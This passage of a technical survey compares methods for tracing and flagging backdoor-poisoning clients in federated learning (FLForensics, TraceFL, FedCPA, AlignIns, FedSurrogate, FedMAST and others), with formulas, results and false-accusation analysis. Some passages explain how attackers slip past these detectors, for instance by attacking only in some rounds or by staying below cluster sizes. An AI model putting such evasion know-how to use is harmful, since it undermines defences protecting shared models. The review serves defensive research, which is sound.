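| A (attacker) | 1.0 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| B (honest) | 1.1 | −1.95 | −0.01 | not needed |
| C (honest) | 0.5 | 0.57 | 1.03 | 1.81 |

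The ratio is the comparison score divided by the influence score. B's influence score is negative, which is enough to clear it. C pushed marked dogs towards "horse", but it pushed the comparison input in the same direction almost twice as hard, as an honest client rich in the target class would. A's effect was much stronger on the marked dogs than on the comparison input.

### Clusters and a threshold

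With many clients, the investigator must decide which ratios are low enough to justify an accusation. FLForensics first groups the clients with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups of points. HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters from the data and leaves isolated points as outliers.

The two scores can have very different ranges, so FLForensics divides each score by its range before measuring distances. In the example, the influence scores span 3.63 and the comparison scores only 1.04. Without scaling, A is 1.36 away from C and 3.64 away from B. With scaling, A is 0.81 away from C and 1.03 away from B, because the difference between A's and C's comparison scores now counts for more. In one experiment that Jia and colleagues plotted, the algorithm separated attackers from honest clients only with scaled distances.

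FLForensics clears every cluster whose average influence score is zero or negative. It then calculates one pooled ratio from all the clients in the remaining clusters:

$$\tau = \frac{\sum_k v_k}{\sum_k u_k}$$

It flags a cluster as malicious if the cluster's ratio is at most $\tau$. Three clients are too few to form real clusters, so the example treats each client as its own cluster. The threshold $\tau$ is then (0.25 + 1.03)/(1.68 + 0.57), or 0.57. A's ratio is 0.15 and C's is 1.81, so it flags only A. Scaling the updates to a norm of 1 would lower the threshold to 0.49, but A would still be the only client flagged.

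Setting the threshold this way avoids choosing a number in advance, but at least one cluster always falls at or below it, because the pooled ratio is a weighted average of the clusters' ratios. If A had never taken part, C would be the only remaining candidate, so its ratio would equal the threshold and the method would accuse it. FLForensics therefore needs other evidence that an attack took place.

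Similarly, if attackers form two clusters with different ratios and no target-rich cluster raises the threshold, the attacker cluster with the higher ratio escapes detection.

The published algorithm compares an outlier's ratio with the threshold without checking that the client's influence score is positive. If client B were an outlier, its ratio would be −0.01 divided by −1.95, or about 0.005, and the method would wrongly flag the client that resisted the backdoor most. An investigator should clear outliers with negative influence scores before looking at their ratios.

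A client's classification also depends partly on the other clients in its cluster. An honest client placed in the attackers' cluster gets the same classification as the attackers, even if its own ratio is above the threshold. The researchers set the minimum cluster size to seven, so a smaller group of attackers can't form its own cluster, but the method can still detect them as outliers.

### What the theorems assume

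Jia and colleagues support the method with three theorems. They begin by defining a poisoning attack. For any attacker $a$, honest client $h$ and check point $t$, the definition requires

$$\ell(w_t+\Delta_t^a)\le \ell(w_t+\Delta_t^h), \qquad \ell'(w_t+\Delta_t^a)\ge \ell'(w_t+\Delta_t^h)$$

where the comparison input is a real example of the target class. The attacker's local model must be at least as good as the honest client's at producing the wrong answer on the misclassified input, and no better at recognising an ordinary example of the target class.

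The theorems also assume that both losses are locally linear, which makes the Taylor expansion exact, and that every client takes part in every saved round. Linearity turns each inequality into one between gradient products. Multiplying by $-\eta_t$ and summing over the rounds gives $u_a \ge u_h$ and $v_a \le v_h$.

The first theorem states that attackers have influence scores at least as high as those of honest clients without much target-class data. The second adds the assumption that a target-rich client's local model has a lower loss on the misclassified input than another honest client's, and concludes that target-rich clients score at least as high as other honest clients. By the third, $v_a-u_a \le v_h-u_h$, so the gap between the comparison score and the influence score is never larger for an attacker than for an honest client. A corollary extends this to the ratios used by the algorithm:

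$$\frac{v_a}{u_a}\le\frac{v_h}{u_h}\quad\text{if } u_a>0 \text{ and } u_h>0$$

The corollary also requires the honest client's comparison score to be zero or higher. If the influence scores were 2 for the attacker and 1 for the honest client, and both comparison scores were −1, the attacker's ratio would be −0.5 and the honest client's −1, the reverse of the order the corollary gives. The paper's verbal description of honest training rules out a negative score, because under it honest updates never raise the loss on an ordinary example of the target class.

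The proofs are short because the definition already contains most of the conclusion. Because the definition covers all honest clients, it also implies that attackers score at least as high as target-rich clients on influence alone. This conflicts with the reason for adding a comparison score, which is that the two groups are hard to tell apart by influence.

The theorems also describe a slightly different method from the one tested. They leave out the scaling of updates, and they use a real comparison input, while most of the experiments used a random one. Scaling can reverse the order of two clients. An attacker with an unscaled score of 2 and an update norm of 4 would drop to 0.5, while an honest client with a score of 1 and a norm of 1 would stay at 1. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold in practice. The theorems help explain why the ratio is worth measuring,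 but the evidence for using it to accuse clients comes from the experiments.

### Results on five datasets

The experiments used CIFAR-10, the small greyscale images of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, tweets from Sentiment140, and ImageNet-Fruits, a set of fruit photographs. Eight of the 40 clients were malicious on ImageNet-Fruits, and 20 of 100 were malicious on each of the other datasets. Every client took part in every round, and the server saved every tenth round.

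For the image datasets, Jia and colleagues assigned each class to one group of clients, gave that group half of the class's examples, and spread the rest evenly over the other groups. On CIFAR-10, where the target class was "bird", each of the ten clients in the bird group would hold about 250 bird pictures and every other client about 28. This separates clients much more clearly than the Dirichlet split in BlockFLA, which produces many clients with intermediate numbers of target-class examples, so it probably makes clustering easier.

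The experiments used three attacks. In the scaling attack, malicious clients add a trigger to copies of their own data and can also enlarge their update, though by default they didn't do so here. The ALIE attack ("a little is enough") uses the same poisoned data but calculates the malicious updates by solving an optimisation problem. The edge attack mislabels unusual inputs, for example by labelling unripe bananas as cucumbers, and uses no trigger.

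The table gives detection accuracy, the share of all clients the method classified correctly. The one-score version leaves out the comparison input and labels a cluster as attackers if its average influence score is positive.

| Dataset | One score: scaling / ALIE / edge | Two scores: scaling / ALIE / edge |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% / 90% / 91% | 100% / 100% / 98% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% / 100% / 92% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
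| MNIST | 90% / 90% / 92% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Sentiment140 | 90% / 90% / 92% | 98% / 100% / 97% |
| ImageNet-Fruits | 90% / 87.5% / 80% | 100% / 100% / 95% |

On CIFAR-10 under the scaling attack, the one-score version flagged all 20 attackers but also ten honest clients, a false positive rate of 12.5%. Its precision was only 67%, despite an accuracy of 90%. The ten honest clients were probably the ones rich in the target class, since the bird group also has ten clients. Adding the comparison score removed all ten false positives.

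The full method made no mistakes in 11 of the 15 tests. Its highest false positive rate was 3.8%, or three of 80 honest clients, on the tweets under the edge attack. Its highest false negative rate was 12.5%, or one of eight attackers, on the fruit photographs. It also missed two of the 20 attackers on CIFAR-10 under the edge attack, which succeeded only 17.4% of the time. Retraining without the accused clients reduced the attack's success rate to 5.6% and slightly raised the model's ordinary accuracy, so an incomplete list of attackers can still help repair a model.

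Poison Forensics, a method from centralised learning that searches for poisoned training examples, also accused ten honest clients on CIFAR-10 under the scaling and ALIE attacks, even though the researchers gave it access to every client's private training data.

It is unclear how much the list of suspects depends on the misclassified input, because the researchers picked one at random for each dataset and reported single figures without a range. On ImageNet-Fruits, they also duplicated every client's scores before clustering because there were only eight attackers and the minimum cluster size was seven. A real investigator wouldn't know the number of attackers and so couldn't tell when duplication was necessary.

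### Which settings made it less accurate

Jia and colleagues varied the main settings on CIFAR-10 under the scaling attack. Unless a row gives a different number, 20 of the 100 clients were attackers.

| Setting | Values tested | Attackers missed | Honest clients accused | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100%, 100%, 99%, 98% |
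| Share of a class held by its group | 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100%, 100%, 100%, 97% |
| Clients sampled per round | 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 100% | 0 in each | 0 in each | 100% in each |
| Check points | 10, 50, 150 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 97%, 100%, 100% |
| Chance of attacking in a round | 100%, 80%, 50%, 20% | 0, 1, 2, 7 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 100%, 99%, 97%, 92% |

A share of 10% means IID data. Detection suffered little from uneven data up to a share of 50%, but at 70% the false negative rate rose to 15%. No honest client was accused at any level, which is encouraging because the comparison score is meant to prevent false accusations of clients rich in the target class. The researchers didn't try fewer than ten attackers because, they say, such attacks don't work well. No experiment here therefore matches BlockFLA's small runs, which had one attacker among ten clients.

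The sampling test relied on the server saving every round. If it had saved only every tenth round, each client would have appeared in about 15 saved rounds at the lowest sampling rate. The paper doesn't test whether that is enough.

The number of attacked rounds matters most. When malicious clients attacked in a random half of the rounds, the backdoor worked 55% of the time, two of the 20 attackers escaped detection, and one honest client was wrongly flagged. When they attacked in only 20% of the rounds, the backdoor's success rate fell to 20%, but the share of attackers that escaped rose to 35%. A part-time attacker's honest updates dilute its influence score because the score sums all the updates the client sent.

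Jia and colleagues also tested attacks at regular intervals and found every attacker, although the attack at the longest interval hardly worked and the method flagged ten honest clients as attackers. These results are harder to interpret because the server also saved rounds at regular intervals. If the two schedules coincided, every saved round would have been attacked. If the server chose which rounds to save at random and kept the choice secret, detection would not depend on the schedules matching.

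### Adaptive attackers and ordinary mistakes

Other tests changed the trigger's appearance or position. In general, FLForensics found the attackers when the backdoor worked and became unreliable when it mostly failed. Jia and colleagues conclude that escaping detection weakens the attack. This tended to hold in the tests with random attack rounds, but some attackers escaped even when the attack was moderately successful. None of these attackers designed its updates to manipulate the two scores.

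An investigator may also start from an input that the model misclassified without any attack. Jia and colleagues suggest using the same ratios to check for this. If every cluster with a positive average influence score has a ratio between 0.2 and 5, the misclassified input and the comparison input look alike, and the investigator should treat the error as an ordinary one. In the five-parameter example, A's ratio of 0.15 falls outside this range and points to an attack. Without A, only C's ratio of 1.81 would remain, and the investigator would stop before accusing C.

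The check correctly identified 48 of 50 inputs that belonged to an attack and 49 of 50 that didn't. But if only 10 in 1,000 misclassified inputs came from an attack, the check would raise about 10 correct alarms and 20 false ones at these rates. It is therefore better suited to inputs that already look suspicious than to screening every mistake. The researchers also leave open whether someone could craft a misclassified input to mislead the method, which matters if the person reporting the input has an interest in who gets blamed.

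FLForensics also worked on one attack in which the malicious clients altered cat pictures so that the model would represent them internally like dogs, but kept the correct labels. It identified all the attackers but also flagged five honest clients. It doesn't work on attacks that make the model worse at everything, because those attacks don't target the misclassified input any more than the comparison input.

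### Tracing rounds and neurons

An earlier method, from *Never Too Late* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), identifies suspicious rounds before accusing clients. It considers attackers who alternate between honest and malicious updates. The server takes one input that triggered the backdoor and measures how similarly each round's global model and the final model respond to it. A sudden change in this similarity suggests that attackers strengthened the backdoor in that round. Three anomaly detectors vote on which changes are suspicious, and the server accuses clients who appear in more than two of the flagged rounds.

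This judges clients by which attack rounds they took part in rather than by their updates, so an honest client doesn't come under suspicion merely because its update favours the target class. Zeng and colleagues calculate that an attacker is at least 25 times as likely as an honest client to appear in two given attack rounds. But with three attackers among 100 clients, any of the 97 honest clients might appear in both by chance, so a client that does is still slightly more likely to be honest than an attacker. Requiring more than two appearances helps a lot. Suppose the server correctly identifies five attack rounds, each with three attackers and seven honest clients. On average, about four honest clients would appear at least twice, but only 0.3 would appear three times or more.

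In tests on MNIST with all attackers using the same trigger, the method had 69% precision and 83% recall with three attackers, but 53% precision and 48% recall with ten. The method also assumes that at least half of the attackers join each attack round. If the server chose ten of 100 clients at random, it would pick two or more of three attackers in only about one round in 39. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail if attackers appear no more often than honest clients.

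Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *TraceFL*, instead follow a single prediction back through the network's neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, and in federated averaging each of those weights is the average of the clients' weights. The sum therefore splits exactly into one part per client. TraceFL multiplies each part by the neuron's effect on the prediction:

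$$c_{k,j} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j}\;p_k\sum_i w^k_{j,i}\,z_i$$

Here $y$ is the model's output, $z_j$ is the output of neuron $j$, $z_i$ are the neuron's inputs, $w^k_{j,i}$ are client $k$'s weights on those inputs, and $p_k$ is client $k$'s share of the data. Suppose a neuron's inputs have the values 1 and 2, and two clients with equal amounts of data have weights of (0.4, 0.5) and (0.2, −0.1). Their parts of the sum are 0.7 and 0. If the neuron's effect on the prediction is 2, their contributions are 1.4 and 0. TraceFL adds up each client's contributions over all active neurons, counting later layers more heavily, and converts the totals into scores that sum to 1.

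Unlike FLForensics, TraceFL examines the clients' complete local models from one round. Most of each local model comes from the global model the client received, and TraceFL's formula divides credit for this inherited part among clients in proportion to their number of examples. If an attacker planted the backdoor in an earlier round and didn't join the examined round, TraceFL can't identify the attacker.

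Gill and colleagues report an average accuracy of 99% on correct predictions, across image and text datasets. But they count a result as correct if the top-ranked client has training data with the predicted label. If CIFAR-10's classes were split over 100 clients with a Dirichlet concentration of 0.3, their usual value, about three-quarters of the clients would have at least one picture of any given class, so picking a client at random would often count as a success. More importantly, a method can score well on this test by finding clients rich in the predicted class, which a backdoor investigator needs to avoid accusing.

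Their test on wrong predictions is more relevant. They relabelled one class at one of ten clients, for instance labelling one kind of tissue as another in a medical dataset, and used TraceFL to find the faulty client. It succeeded every time on the four image datasets and 94–100% of the time on two text datasets. FedDebug, an earlier method that looks for clients whose neurons respond unusually, averaged 32% on the image datasets. This suggests that tracing a prediction through the network can separate a faulty client from honest ones in a single round. It is unclear how well this would work with several attackers, a trigger, and a backdoor built up over many rounds. TraceFL was also tested with up to 1,000 clients, but only ten took part in each round, so there were still only ten candidates.

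*ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models by tracing each generated token (a word or part of a word) to the clients. It examines only some of the network's later layers to save computation, and reports an average accuracy of 98.6%. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that methods for finding malicious clients in federated learning don't carry over to code-completion models, whose developers don't keep gradient information from training.

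## Ranking clients during training when the trigger is unknown

The methods described so far start from an input that the model got wrong. A server trying to stop a backdoor during training usually has no such input. Without marked dogs, it can't calculate the backdoor loss or the Fisher diagonal for the backdoor task, so it can't list the backdoor parameters. It has only the clients' updates and perhaps a record of earlier ones. Many defences therefore identify which parameters or layers matter most in each client's update, compare the clients, and flag those that differ from the rest.

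A client can differ from the rest without attacking. Updates are commonly compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two updates point in the same direction, 0 if their directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In the five-parameter example, it is 0.45 for attacker A and honest client C, −0.12 for B and C, and −0.93 for A and B. B's update is the least like the others, even though B is honest and its update weakens the backdoor. An investigator with marked dogs would learn this from the influence scores, but a server without marked dogs can't tell whether B differs because it is attacking.

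### Comparing what matters to each client

Han, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis*, proposed FedCPA. It measures a parameter's importance to client $k$ by multiplying its value after local training by the amount it changed:

$$q^k_i = \left|w^k_i\,\Delta^k_i\right|$$

A weight of 0.5 that changed by 0.02 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.01 that changed by the same amount scores 0.0002. Unlike the Fisher diagonal, this calculation needs no data.

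Han and colleagues found that honest training mostly reorders parameters of middling importance. The most and least important ones keep roughly the same ranks, even when data are uneven. Poisoned training disturbs both ends of the ranking more. FedCPA therefore lists each client's most important 1% of parameters, $T_k$, and least important 1%, $B_k$, and compares clients $j$ and $k$ with

$$\text{sim}(j,k) = J(T_j,T_k) + J(B_j,B_k) + r_T + r_B$$

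$J$ is the number of parameters on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 100 parameters share 60, $J$ is 60/140, or 0.43. $r_T$ and $r_B$ measure how similarly the two clients rank the parameters they share, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A client's normality score is its average similarity to the clients in the round plus its similarity to the previous global model. The server rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Clients that score below about 0.38 get no weight in the average, and those above about 0.62 get full weight. The server therefore always leaves out the lowest-scoring client, even if nobody is attacking.

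The main tests used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and a Dirichlet concentration of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, FedCPA cut the backdoor's success rate from 71.0% to 21.9% when the attackers' poisoning ratio was 50%, and from 50.9% to 12.5% when it was 80%. The results depended heavily on the length of the lists. When the lists held 0.5% or 5% of the parameters instead of 1%, the backdoor succeeded 63.4% or 51.6% of the time, respectively, which was no better than with no defence. BlockFLA's results could depend just as heavily on its choice of κ.

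Leaving out the least important parameters raised the attack's success rate to 36.8%, compared with 18.9% when leaving out the most important ones. Han and colleagues think attacks use parameters that honest training leaves idle. If so, a server that doesn't know the trigger shouldn't look only at the most important parameters.

In 2024, Huang, Ye and colleagues, in *Parameter Disparities Dissection for Backdoor Defense in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, returned to the Fisher diagonal. In their method, FDCR, each client calculates the diagonal on its own training data, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and sends it to the server. The server multiplies each client's update by these importance values and measures how far the result is from the average:

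$$\tilde g_k = I_k \odot \frac{\Delta^k}{\lambda}, \qquad V_k = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\tilde g_i - \tilde g_{k,i}\right)^2$$

Here $I_k$ holds the client's importance values, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, $\lambda$ is the clients' learning rate, $\tilde g$ is the weighted average of all the $\tilde g_k$, and $d$ is the number of parameters. The server clusters the discrepancies $V_k$ and removes the clients in the cluster with the higher average. If five clients had discrepancies of 2, 3, 2, 9 and 8, the server would remove the last two.

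With three attackers among ten clients on CIFAR-10 and a concentration of 0.5, the backdoor failed 41% of the time without a defence and 91% of the time with FDCR. At 0.3, the figures were 45% and 94%. When Huang and colleagues left the importance values out of a simpler version of the method, the backdoor's failure rate fell from 90% to 29% at 0.5 and from 93% to 73% at 0.3.

The results also depended on the clustering algorithm. On Fashion-MNIST at a concentration of 0.5, the backdoor failed 88% of the time with the paper's chosen algorithm, 18% with another and less than 1% with a third. Excluding clients could also lower accuracy. In one CIFAR-10 test with two attackers, accuracy was 54.5%, compared with 62.2% without a defence.

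FDCR's main weakness as a source of evidence is that the server can't check the Fisher values without the clients' data, so it has to rely on the clients it suspects to report them honestly.

### Signs of the largest changes

AlignIns, the defence by Xu and colleagues, uses only the updates and the global model. The sign check described earlier covers the 30% of parameters that each client changed most, $T_k$, and gives the client a score of

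$$m_k = \frac{1}{|T_k|}\sum_{i\in T_k}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\mathrm{sgn}(\Delta^k_i) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_j \mathrm{sgn}(\Delta^j_i)\Big)\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the sign matches the majority of clients and 0 otherwise. AlignIns also calculates the cosine similarity between the client's update and the current global model. It removes any client that is more than one standard deviation from the median of all clients on either measure, so it can remove a client for agreeing with the majority unusually well.

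One standard deviation is a tight limit. Even without an attack, if the measures were normally distributed, about 32% of clients would exceed the limit on any one measure, and about 53% would exceed it on at least one of two independent measures. Xu and colleagues describe the limits as a way to trade accuracy for safety. Their proof that the damage stays bounded assumes that fewer than a third of the clients are malicious and that the limits are wide enough to keep a minimum number of updates, which is 12 when four of 20 clients are attackers.

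In the AlignIns paper's tests with 20% attackers, the method cut the average backdoor success rate on IID CIFAR-10 from 61.7% to 2.2%. It also remained effective in tests that varied the concentration from 0.1 to 1.0 with 20% and 30% attackers. But identifying the attackers accounts for only part of this improvement. On non-IID data, removing suspicious clients still left a backdoor success rate of 47.0%. The rate fell to 1.7% only when the server also shrank the remaining updates to their median size, which limits the damage without identifying anyone.

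Other researchers got much worse results. *FedSurrogate* tested AlignIns on CIFAR-10 with the same number of clients, share of attackers and concentration. The backdoor succeeded 87.8% of the time, and AlignIns flagged a smaller share of attackers (33.5%) than of honest clients (40.3%). On CIFAR-100, it flagged every attacker and only 6.2% of honest clients. The two papers used different networks and different shares of poisoned examples, which may explain some of the disagreement. In three further tests, *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* measured false positive rates of 51.8% to 65.2% for AlignIns, around or above what the tight limits would produce by chance.

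### Biases in the last layer

Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues, in *Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection*, examine far fewer numbers. A network's last layer adds a number, called a bias, to each class's score, and that number is the same for every picture. Their method, Bias Outlier Detection (BOD), inspects only these biases, which are ten of the roughly 538,000 parameters in their CIFAR-10 network.

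The biases are informative because they respond directly to the labels. In one training step, the bias for "horse" changes in proportion to the share of examples labelled "horse" minus the model's average predicted probability of "horse". Suppose every client has 10% of each class and an attacker relabels half of its dogs as horses. Its labels are then 15% horse and 5% dog, which stands out against the other clients' 10% of each.

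With uneven data, it would hardly stand out. If each client's mix of classes follows a Dirichlet distribution with a concentration of 0.5, about a quarter of honest clients have more than 15% horses. Wilkerson and colleagues found attackers much harder to distinguish when handwritten digits were spread unevenly across clients. The biases also can't show whether the extra horses carry a plus sign, so an honest client with many images of the target class could easily be mistaken for an attacker.

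BOD clears a client only if it meets three conditions:

- Its smallest bias change is above the 75th percentile for the round.
- Its largest bias change is below the median.
- Either the standard deviation or the skewness of its changes is below the median.

Taken literally, the condition on the smallest change rejects about three-quarters of the clients in every round. With nine honest clients and one attacker, BOD would clear at most three clients and flag at least six honest ones. Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge false positives but report only the model's accuracy and the backdoor's success rate, which they consider better measures of a defence.

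By those measures, BOD worked well when attackers were rare. Against the same dog-to-horse attack as in BlockFLA, with one attacker among ten clients and IID data, it cut the attack's success rate from 91.0% to 8.3% but also lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 73.7%. On digits from 3,383 clients, the backdoor succeeded 0.8% of the time when 10% of clients were attackers and 98.7% of the time when 30% were. Adding the robust learning rate of Ozdayi and colleagues reduced the 98.7% to 1.5%, which protects the model but doesn't improve the list of suspects.

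### Layers on which clients disagree

The defence in *FedSurrogate* looks for critical layers instead of critical parameters. It assumes that attackers push some layers in a direction that honest clients don't, so these layers should show the most disagreement. For each layer $\ell$, the server averages the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) over all pairs of the $n$ clients:

$$d_\ell = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j<k}\left(1-\cos(\Delta^j_\ell,\Delta^k_\ell)\right)$$

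If the parameters in the five-parameter example formed one layer, the three distances would be 0.55, 1.12 and 1.93, with an average of 1.20. FedSurrogate divides each layer's average by the median over all layers and keeps the five layers with the highest results. It repeats the selection every round, so the selected layers can change. It selects five layers even when there is no attack, and uneven data can also make clients disagree about a layer.

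The server then clusters the clients by their updates to these layers and provisionally trusts the largest cluster, which must contain more than half of them. This is where the method needs an honest majority. In a second check, it scores each client on a fixed set of later layers:

$$a_k = \cos\left(w^k - \bar w,\ \bar w - w_t\right)$$

Here $\bar w$ is the weighted average of the clients' models. The score compares how a client's model differs from this average with the direction in which the average client moved. The server averages the scores over rounds, removes trusted clients with unusually high scores, and clears suspects with low scores.

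The paper describes high values of this score as typical of honest clients, but its rule treats them as suspicious. The rule seems right, because the formula gives a high score to a client that moves further than average in the common direction and a low score to one that moves less far. In the experiments, attackers trained for five epochs per round and honest clients for two, so attackers may have scored high partly because they trained longer. An attacker that trained for two epochs might be harder to find.

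The second check helps honest clients. The server clears a suspect only if its score is below a cutoff. Raising the maximum cutoff from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 24.7% to 3.7%, while the share of attackers caught stayed at 99.8%. The main CIFAR-10 tests, which also used 0.4, had higher false positive rates of 5.2% to 9.1%.

FedSurrogate replaces the critical layers of a flagged client's model with those of the most similar trusted client and keeps the other layers. The result gets a weight of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for clients that the second check cleared. A wrongly flagged client therefore still contributes something to the global model, which it wouldn't if it were excluded.

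The main tests used 20 clients, four attackers and a concentration of 0.5. FedSurrogate caught at least 98.8% of attackers in every test on four image datasets. Its false positive rate was about 1% on the two simplest datasets and 2.3% to 9.1% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Against one attack that targeted particular layers, the rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 16.4%, or between two and three of the 16 honest clients.

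FLAME, the closest competing defence, had a false positive rate of 31–32% across twelve tests. The rate probably barely changed because FLAME always keeps a cluster of more than half the clients. If it keeps 11 of the 16 honest clients, it rejects the other five, or 31%. A false positive rate can thus depend more on how many clients a method is designed to keep than on how suspicious the rejected clients look.

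FedSurrogate failed before attackers reached half of the clients. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% attackers, then rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%. The minimum size of the trusted cluster probably explains this. With 20 clients, the cluster must contain at least 11. If nine clients are malicious, a cluster free of attackers must include all 11 honest clients, which would be impossible if unusual data kept even one of them out.

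### An auditor with clean data

*FL-OA* avoids the need for an honest majority because its outside auditor compares clients with an update trained on clean data instead of with each other. The auditor makes the comparison only on the parameters that seem most important in the client's update, according to the score

$$P^k_i = |\Delta^k_i| + \frac{\big|\,|\Delta^k_i| - m_i\,\big|}{m_i + \epsilon}$$

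where $m_i$ is the median size of the clients' changes to parameter $i$ and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a client changes a parameter by 0.02 and the median is 0.001, the score is about 19. If it changes another by 0.3 and the median is 0.1, the score is only 2.3. The formula therefore favours parameters that other clients barely touch, which could belong to a backdoor or to a class that few clients have.

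The auditor keeps the top 30% of parameters in each client's update and sets the rest to zero. The client's trust score is the cosine similarity between the result and the auditor's update, or zero if the similarity is negative. The auditor scales all updates to the same size before the server weights clients by their trust scores. FL-OA also changes how honest clients train so that their updates vary less.

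The tests used 100 clients, with 20 per round and up to 70% malicious. When 70% of clients were malicious and used an attack that reverses the signs of many changes, FL-OA reached 66.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with IID data and 61.0% at a concentration of 0.1. Plain averaging reached 19.7% and 15.7%. With half the clients malicious, comparing only the top 30% of parameters instead of all of them raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by one to four percentage points on the smaller of two networks, but did not consistently raise it on the larger one.

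These results show that the model can still learn when most clients are malicious, but they don't show that FL-OA stops backdoors, because the paper measures only ordinary accuracy, which a backdoor barely affects. The paper also doesn't report how many honest clients received low trust scores.

The auditor's data can be unrepresentative too. In one CIFAR-10 setting with a concentration of 0.1, the auditor had 382 pictures, 79% of them from a single class. An honest client with few pictures of that class could easily disagree with the auditor. FL-OA doesn't need most clients to be honest, but it needs an honest auditor whose data resemble the clients' data.

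### Several signals at once

Attackers can confine their changes to a small part of the model or disguise them as ordinary training, so a defence that examines only one kind of evidence may miss them. FedMAST, from *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, therefore replaces the list of backdoor parameters with 28 features of the whole update, including its size, its similarity to the other updates, and how much of the change is in the last layer.

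For 22 of the features, the server calculates each client's distance from the round's median and divides it by the typical distance. Suppose five updates have sizes of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.4. The median is 1.2 and the median distance from it is 0.1. FedMAST multiplies that median distance by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 0.148. The largest update is 1.2 above the median, so its score is 1.2/0.148, or about 8. An average would be less reliable because the outlier would raise it.

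FedMAST combines the features into seven scores. Three can lead directly to a flag:

- The round score finds the group of features in which the client is most unusual compared with the other clients in the round.
- The squeeze score combines pairs of related features, so that two moderate deviations can count as one large one. Deviations of 2.5 on both features give $\sqrt{2.5^2+2.5^2}$, or about 3.5.
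- The history score compares the client with updates the server accepted in earlier rounds.

The server flags a client if at least two of these scores are unusually high for the round. A spectral score can flag a client on its own. It measures whether the changes in certain layers are concentrated in one pattern or spread over many, and accumulates evidence from all the rounds a client joined. The remaining three scores can't flag a client by themselves, but FedMAST includes them when it ranks clients by the highest of their seven scores. One of the three, which measures how far an update's features are from those of previously accepted updates, also helps the server decide which updates to accept.

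This variety was necessary because different scores detected different attacks. In one attack, the spectral score alone identified 89% of malicious updates, while each of the three direct scores identified less than 2%. In another, the direct scores identified all of the malicious updates and the spectral score identified none. Switching off the spectral score reduced the share of malicious updates caught in the first attack from 99.7% to 29.6%.

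The main tests used CIFAR-10, with ten of 100 clients per round, a concentration of 0.9 and one to four attackers per round. Against six attacks, FedMAST kept the backdoor's average success rate between 0.9% and 2.6% over the last 100 rounds. It accepted no malicious updates in four of the tests, 3.5% of them in another and 7.7% in the hardest. The false positive rate ranged from 4.2% to 23.8%. FedMAST also rejected every update from an attacker designed with knowledge of the method, along with 14.7% of honest updates.

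In a separate test of the hardest attack, the average success rate rose from 1.3% with one attacker among the ten clients to 3.1% with three and 8.2% with five. At concentrations between 0.3 and 0.7, the false positive rate ranged from 24.4% to 29.4%.

### The methods side by side

In the table, a "flagged" client is one that a method excludes, replaces or treats as malicious. The share of attackers is out of all clients, except for FedMAST, where it is out of the clients in a round.

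| Method | What replaces the backdoor parameters | How it scores a client | Attackers assumed | Attackers tested | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedCPA (2023) | Most and least important 1% of parameters | Similarity to other clients and the previous global model | No stated limit | 20% in main tests | Not reported |
| FDCR (2024) | Fisher values from each client's own data | Distance from the average weighted update | No stated limit | 20%, 30% | Not reported |
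| AlignIns (2025) | 30% of parameters with the largest changes | Agreement with majority signs, and similarity to the global model | Under a third, for the proof | 20%, 30% | 6–65% in others' tests |
| BOD (2025) | Biases in the last layer | Extremes, spread and skewness of the changes | No stated limit | 10%, 30% | Not reported |
| FedSurrogate (May 2026) | Five layers with the most disagreement | Cluster membership, then movement relative to the average | Under half | 10–45% | 1–9%, 16% against one attack |
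| FL-OA (August 2026) | 30% of parameters, chosen by size and rarity of change | Similarity to an auditor's update | No limit, but needs clean data | 0–70% | Not reported |
| FedMAST (September 2026) | 28 features of the update | Seven scores | No stated limit | 10–50% | 4–29% |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods fairly, because the papers used different attacks, networks and data. FedSurrogate's low false positive rates were measured on 20 clients that took part in every round, so its running scores covered 100 rounds per client, compared with about 20 rounds for a FedMAST client. The missing false positive rates matter more for accusing clients than for defending the model, since a model can stay accurate even if the server rejects many honest clients.

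### Rare but honest data

The earlier warning about false accusations when attackers are rare applies here too. In a test with one attacker per round and a false positive rate of 16.3%, FedMAST rejected on average about 0.97 updates from attackers and 1.5 from honest clients each round, so about 60% of the rejected updates came from honest clients. Accuracy stayed at 94.6%, which suggests the other clients made up for the lost data.

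Repeating the test over many rounds helps only if the mistakes fall on different clients each time. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* found that they often fell on the same ones. Across the six main experiments, five clients accounted for 6.5% of honest appearances but 33.2% of wrongful rejections. The server rejected their updates 69.2% of the time. If the server ranked clients by how often it had rejected them, these five would be near the top, and more rounds would make them look more suspicious.

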